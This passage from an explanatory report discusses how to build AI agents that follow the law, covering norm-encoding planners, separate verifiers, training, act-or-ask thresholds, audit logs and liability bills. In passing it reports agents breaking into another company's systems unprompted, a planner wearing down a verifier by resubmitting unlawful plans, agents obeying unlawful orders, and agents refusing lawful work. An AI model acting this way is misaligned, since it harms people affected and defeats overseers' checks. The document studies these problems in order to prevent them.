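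Copyright-Bench leaves out fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without a licence. This hardly matters for a company printing a stock photograph on T-shirts, but it would matter for an agent illustrating a review or a parody. A copyright notice also doesn't show whether the user has bought a licence, so the agents that assumed the folder was licensed could have been right in a real office. But they could have used a public-domain photograph that would have worked equally well, and guaranteeing such a lawful option makes the test fairer.

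Leaving out defences makes the scores easier to interpret, because agents can't excuse a violation with a clever argument. But it also lets an agent get a perfect score by literal matching. None of the five benchmarks tests whether an agent would recognise a case like the snoring passenger in the railway station.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Sometimes even lawyers can't supply a settled answer key. Imperial and colleagues cite Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity. A federal district court in California issued a decision on 9 March 2026. Later that year, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the decision, cancelling its legal effect, and sent the case back to the district court.

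Vacating a decision doesn't by itself establish that the losing side was right. An agent that consulted the March decision soon after it appeared would have found the governing authority and could have applied it correctly. If it had stored the result as a rule, it would have been relying on a vacated decision by the end of the year. The correct answer to a question that depended on that decision would then have been "undetermined", but ScrapeBench has only two labels for a website, and its designers removed websites with conditional restrictions to keep the labels clear.

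## Designing agents that take account of legal rules

An agent that classes a legal question as "undetermined" still has to do something. A delivery robot that can't tell whether it counts as a vehicle can enter the park, stay outside or ask someone. Its designers largely determine which it does by choosing where in the software to put the rules and how the agent should handle doubt.

### Rules in the planner

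One place for the rules is the planner, the part of an agent that works out a sequence of actions. The earthquake agent works this way. Shams and colleagues write each norm as a list of five items:

$$n = \langle type,\ trigger,\ target,\ deadline,\ penalty \rangle$$

The type is either an obligation or a prohibition. The trigger is an action, and the norm comes into force when the agent completes it. The target is the action that the norm requires or forbids. The deadline counts time units from the end of the trigger, and the penalty is what the agent loses by violating the norm. The ban on building a shelter soon after a shock becomes:

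$$\langle forbidden,\ detectShock,\ buildShelter,\ 3,\ 5 \rangle$$

Suppose the agent finishes detecting a shock at time 10, so the ban runs until time 13. The survivors' camp, which needs the shelter, is worth 18. If the rescuers start building at time 11, the plan is worth 18 − 5 = 13. If they wait until the ban has ended, it is worth the full 18. The planner compares the two values and chooses to wait, unless waiting would mean giving up another goal worth more than 5.

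Even this small norm needs interpreting, because Shams and colleagues' definition allows a prohibition to forbid either starting the target action before the deadline, or both starting and finishing it by then. Building a shelter takes 4 time units, so nobody could violate the second version of the ban, which would require starting and finishing within 3.

The format suits duties triggered by an event, such as the duty to report a data breach. It suits the park ban less well, because nothing the robot does triggers the ban. The planner also assumes that the agent knows every action open to it and that anything no norm prohibits is permitted. On the open web, an action may seem permitted only because the agent hasn't yet found the norm that prohibits it. The agent can replan when circumstances change, including when someone imposes a new norm, but somebody has to tell it about the norm.

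### Rules in a verifier or in training

Designers can instead leave the planner unchanged and add a verifier, a separate program that approves or rejects each proposed action. Developers can then update the legal part without changing the rest. A verifier can also keep some kinds of pressure from affecting the decision. Language models broke far more rules when a request came from a senior executive, but a verifier that receives only the facts and the proposed action has no information about who made the request or how urgent it is.

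The drawback is that a verifier depends on how the planner describes the action. A series of steps that each look lawful can add up to an unlawful act. The planner can also wear the verifier down. Suppose the verifier wrongly approves 1 per cent of unlawful plans, and its mistakes are independent. A planner that keeps submitting unlawful plans will get at least one through in 100 attempts with probability

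$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Designers can prevent much of this by limiting resubmissions and having a person look at any plan that passes after many rejections.

The remaining option is to train the agent to obey the law. Developers already train language models by having people or other models rate the outputs against written specifications, then adjusting the model to score better (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*). Those specifications could include legal rules. A trained agent can apply a rule that nobody has encoded, which neither a planner nor a simple verifier can do. But its developers can't easily inspect what it learned, and a court may change the law after training ends.

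| Where the rules sit | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Compares lawful and unlawful plans before acting | Someone has to encode every norm and set every penalty |
| Separate verifier | Developers can audit and update it alone | It knows only what the planner reports |
| Training | Covers rules that nobody encoded | No guarantee of compliance, and the law may change |

Kolt and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees of compliance from probable compliance. Shams and colleagues provide a formal guarantee by proving that their program finds the right plans, but only for the norms it contains. Training gives probable compliance at best. A company whose agent handles anything serious would benefit from combining formal proof with training, for instance by having a trained model find and read the rules and a separate verifier check the proposed actions.

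### Act, refrain or ask

None of these designs settles what the agent should do when people could reasonably disagree about a category. Suppose the robot has a parcel for someone in the park, and the by-law leaves it unclear whether a delivery robot is a vehicle. Let $p$ be the probability that entering would be a violation. The other numbers are invented:

- Delivering the parcel has a benefit $B = 100$.
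- If entering is a violation, it causes a loss $L = 1{,}000$.
- Asking a person who always answers correctly costs $c = 9$, for the delay and the person's time.

If the robot enters without asking, it gains $B$ for certain and loses $L$ with probability $p$. If it asks, it enters only when the answer is that entry is lawful. The expected values are:

$$
\text{act: } B - pL \qquad \text{refrain: } 0 \qquad \text{ask: } (1-p)B - c
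$$

| Probability of a violation | Act | Refrain | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95 | 0 | 90.5 | Act |
| 5% | 50 | 0 | 86 | Ask |
| 20% | −100 | 0 | 71 | Ask |
| 50% | −400 | 0 | 41 | Ask |
| 95% | −850 | 0 | −4 | Refrain |

Asking is better than acting when

$$(1-p)B - c > B - pL, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{c}{L-B} = \frac{9}{900} = 1\%$$

and better than refraining when

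$$(1-p)B - c > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p < 1 - \frac{c}{B} = 91\%$$

A robot that could not ask anyone would enter whenever $p$ was below $B/L$, or 10 per cent. Being able to ask therefore makes the robot more cautious when a violation is fairly unlikely, and more useful when a violation is quite likely but not certain. The range of $p$ in which asking is best narrows as the loss from asking, $c$, increases, and disappears when $c$ reaches 90.

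People don't always answer correctly, as Waymo's remote assistant showed at the school bus. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, asking is worth

$$(1-p)(1-e)B + pe(B-L) - c$$

With an error rate of 5 per cent, asking is best only when $p$ is between about 1.6 and 61 per cent. Above about 61 per cent, the risk that the person wrongly approves a violation outweighs the chance of a lawful delivery.

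But if the robot expects to make 50 similar deliveries, and one question would settle the status of all of them, asking first is better than acting whenever $p$ exceeds 9/45,000, or 0.02 per cent. A company with a fleet of robots should therefore ask about almost any real doubt before it sends them out.

Estimating $p$ is the hard part. To use the 1 per cent threshold, the robot has to distinguish a risk of 1 in 200 from a risk of 1 in 50. A language model whose answer changes when someone rephrases the question probably can't do that. Designers could test a model by collecting 1,000 cases in which it estimated the risk at 1 per cent and having lawyers review them. If the estimates are accurate, the lawyers should find about 10 violations. If they found 50, the robot would be entering in many cases where it should have asked.

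### Is the law then just a price?

$L$ has to represent the loss from a violation whether or not anyone notices it. A designer could easily set $L$ to the fine the company expects to pay instead. If the fine is 1,000 and the council catches one offender in 20, the expected fine is only 50. The robot would then enter for a benefit of 100 even if it were certain that entry was illegal.

Even then, the agent will break the rule if the benefit is large enough, just as the value of the hospital could outweigh the penalty for handing out poisoned water. A council that bans vehicles usually isn't offering to sell entry to whoever values it most, so an agent that reasons this way misinterprets the prohibition.

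The usual reply is to make some prohibitions hard constraints, outside the calculation. Designers might do this for violence, fraud and breaking into computers, and leave minor rules to the calculation.

This works well when the agent knows that a plan is illegal. When it is unsure, the designers still need to set a probability threshold, because an agent that rejected every plan with any chance of being a crime would never do anything. They could require the agent to ask or refrain whenever the probability of a serious offence exceeds, say, 0.1 per cent. That threshold is as arbitrary as a penalty, but it stays the same however valuable the parcel is.

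### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to be loyal to their principals, the people who instruct them, but to refuse illegal acts even when a principal orders them. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only as far as breaking it would hurt the principal. This description fits a robot that considers only the expected fine when deciding whether to obey.

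The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues covers only agents that can do anything at a computer as competently as a human expert, although they concede that a legal definition would have to include less capable systems. They care most about central parts of constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs), and don't ask agents to obey every law. They note that it matters more that an agent refrain from murder than from jaywalking.

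O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for requiring agents to follow the law is strongest in government. Officials often enjoy legal immunity, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter them. A human official may also refuse an unlawful order, and a government that replaced such officials with agents that obey unlawful orders would lose that safeguard. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require tests of an agent's obedience to the law before a government could deploy it in a sensitive role. They are less sure about private companies, since a licensing system could obstruct innovation and personal liberty. A lighter alternative would require developers to disclose which laws they tell their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so.

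US law currently imposes duties on people and organisations, not on software. O'Keefe and colleagues would change this by treating agents as "legal actors" that have duties but need not have rights.

O'Keefe and colleagues favor using law instead of values that a developer chooses, mainly because law has more legitimacy. In a republic, elected representatives make the law, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. Ethics has no comparable procedure. The argument is much weaker where a ruler writes the laws to suit himself, as in Hart's example of courts under the Nazis. An agent that followed those laws would refuse to help the regime's critics. Even in a republic, a law-following agent could do a great deal of lawful harm, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that obedience to law won't always be enough.

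They also accept that an agent should sometimes take an action that may be illegal, because it is often hard to predict how a law applies and because they think some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop. They leave open how much risk an agent may take. The thresholds for acting and asking are meant to set that limit.

### Whose interpretation counts?

In one of the two approaches O'Keefe and colleagues consider, an agent interprets uncertain law by relying on its own judgment of the legal materials. But it might reach a conclusion that hardly any lawyer would accept, and regularly acting on such conclusions could destabilise the legal order.

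They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide. When US federal courts have to apply state law to a question the state's courts haven't settled, they similarly guess how the state's highest court would rule. That guess must not take into account that a judge is easy to bribe. An agent's prediction would likewise have to exclude the possibility of hiding evidence, intimidating jurors or obtaining a presidential pardon, because otherwise the agent would be predicting whether it could escape punishment.

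Under this approach, the robot at the park gate can treat $p$ as the probability that a court with all the evidence would find a violation. If courts interpret the rule by its purpose, the agent must consider that purpose to predict their decisions accurately, but its own opinion of the purpose carries no extra weight.

Predicting how a court would rule doesn't work where no court will hear the question. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that courts are unlikely to rule on many of the rules that bind the US executive branch. The president can issue interpretations that bind the branch, usually through government lawyers. If Congress required government agents to follow the law, an agent might refuse an order that the president's lawyers had declared legal. O'Keefe and colleagues don't settle whether Congress could require this.

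Relying on courts also concentrates power. If every agent followed the latest ruling, a single district judge could change the behaviour of all of them at once, even by mistake. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law that governs such agents to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

They regard lost state capacity as perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal. A government that must prove that its agents obey the law before using them may adopt AI too slowly to do its job well. They are optimistic about designing requirements that avoid this, but haven't yet done so.

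### Legal alignment

Kolt, O'Keefe and colleagues describe a wider research programme with three strands, which they call legal alignment. Researchers would build systems that comply with the content of law, adapt methods of legal interpretation to guide systems in unfamiliar situations, and borrow legal concepts to make systems more reliable and trustworthy. Kolt and colleagues treat compliance with law as the minimum for acceptable behaviour, to which developers can add other safeguards.

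Complying with the law requires deciding which country's law applies. Suppose a German company runs an agent on servers in Ireland, and the agent deletes a file belonging to someone in Brazil. Kolt and colleagues say the choice of law could depend on the location of the developer, the user, the servers or the people affected. They suggest giving agents up-to-date collections of each jurisdiction's law and instructions for choosing among them. They also ask who has the authority to choose, since a company that could choose freely might pick the law most convenient for it.

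One approach is to have an agent obey the rules that would apply to it if it were human, whether or not they legally apply to software. An agent that markets a product would refrain from fraud, even though the law doesn't treat the agent as a fraudster. This is a sensible starting point for crimes and torts, but it works badly for rules about machines. If a website forbids automated access but lets people read it, an agent following only the rules for humans would conclude that it could access the site. Designers also need to include the rules that apply specifically to software.

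Kolt and colleagues also leave the method of interpretation open. They list textualism, which puts the wording first, and purposivism, which puts the purpose first, as options for the designer. This lets lawyers of different schools support the programme. But in Mary's case, the choice of method can decide whether she broke the law, depending on the definitions the court starts with. If the developer chooses, a private company again settles what the agent may do, which is one of the faults Kolt and colleagues find in current methods. A legislature could choose instead, or developers could fall back on predicting what the courts would do.

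### What a court would need to see

A court can't review an agent's interpretation unless it knows what the interpretation was. O'Keefe and colleagues note that someone has to be able to tell a good-faith effort to follow the law from a rationalisation. A log that contains only the robot's route wouldn't allow this. A more useful one would look something like this:

| What to record | Example entry |
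|---|---|
| Facts, with their source and time | Camera at 14:02: sign reading "No vehicles", path empty for 60 metres |
| Rule, with the version in force | Park by-law, text as of 1 May |
| Disputed term and possible readings | "Vehicle": anything with wheels and a motor, or only what carries people |
| Estimate and its basis | 30 per cent chance of a violation; no court ruling found |
| Question, evidence sent and answer | Photograph sent to the parks office; answer: may enter at walking pace |
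| Action | Entered at 14:09 at 4 km/h |

An agent should record which version of a rule it applied, to protect the company if a higher court later overturns a decision the agent relied on. Recording the readings of the rule that it rejected helps show whether it stopped looking as soon as it found a convenient one. The agent should also record the evidence it sent with each question to a person, because a wrong answer may be due to a blurred photograph. It should log its refusals too, since otherwise nobody will notice when it turns down lawful work.

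The agent should write each log entry before it acts, in a store that it can't edit, but this doesn't prove that the recorded reason caused the action. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits of AI developers, says it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. The company should therefore also keep the exact model and its inputs, so that an expert could rerun the robot's decision with one change, such as a parcel that it could deliver without entering the park. If the robot then interprets "vehicle" broadly, the argument in its log was probably an excuse for entering the park.

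The user's authorisation needs to be recorded separately from the agent's legal reasoning. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes a draft US bill that would let consumers appoint agents to deal with large online platforms. The authorisation would have to be documented, limited in scope and revocable. Such a record would show what the user allowed the agent to do, but not how the agent interpreted the law.

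### Who answers for a wrong reading?

Courts can't fine or imprison a software agent, so a person or company has to answer for its mistakes. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's overview of US law, explains that an influential summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A business may therefore be bound by a contract its software made without human review. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer. People harmed by an agent can also sue for negligence if a company deployed it without reasonable safeguards.

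Criminal law is a poorer fit because it often requires a guilty state of mind. Johnson (2026) writes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't pursue a charge under the present statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, thinks that the defence of ignorance weakens with each incident, because developers now know what their agents can do.

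On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to close this gap. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarises its terms:

- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would face criminal and civil liability for failing to implement reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack.
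- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

Recklessness usually means consciously taking an unjustified risk, and it isn't obvious how a court would find that in software. The agent's log might help. Suppose an agent wrongly reads a notice on a server as permission to enter. If it had recorded a 40 per cent chance that entry was unauthorised and entered without asking, a prosecutor could call that reckless. If it had recorded a 0.5 per cent chance on good evidence, the entry would look more like an honest mistake.

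This gives companies a reason to keep no log. Lawmakers could remove that incentive by requiring a log, or by letting courts presume that a missing log would have counted against the company.

The bill would cover only hacking, so it wouldn't decide who pays when an agent misreads a copyright notice or a privacy law. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on liability for henchmen and treat liability for a law-following agent that breaks the law as a separate question. A contract may already settle that question. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. That is hard to justify when the developer chose how the agent interprets rules and the customer couldn't change it, but easier when the customer switched off the option to ask.

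The bill hasn't become law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (18 November 2026) still listed it among the proposals before lawmakers, alongside a similar bill, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and some Republicans also support regulating AI, but President Trump has resisted measures that could hinder the industry. If the present Congress ends without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
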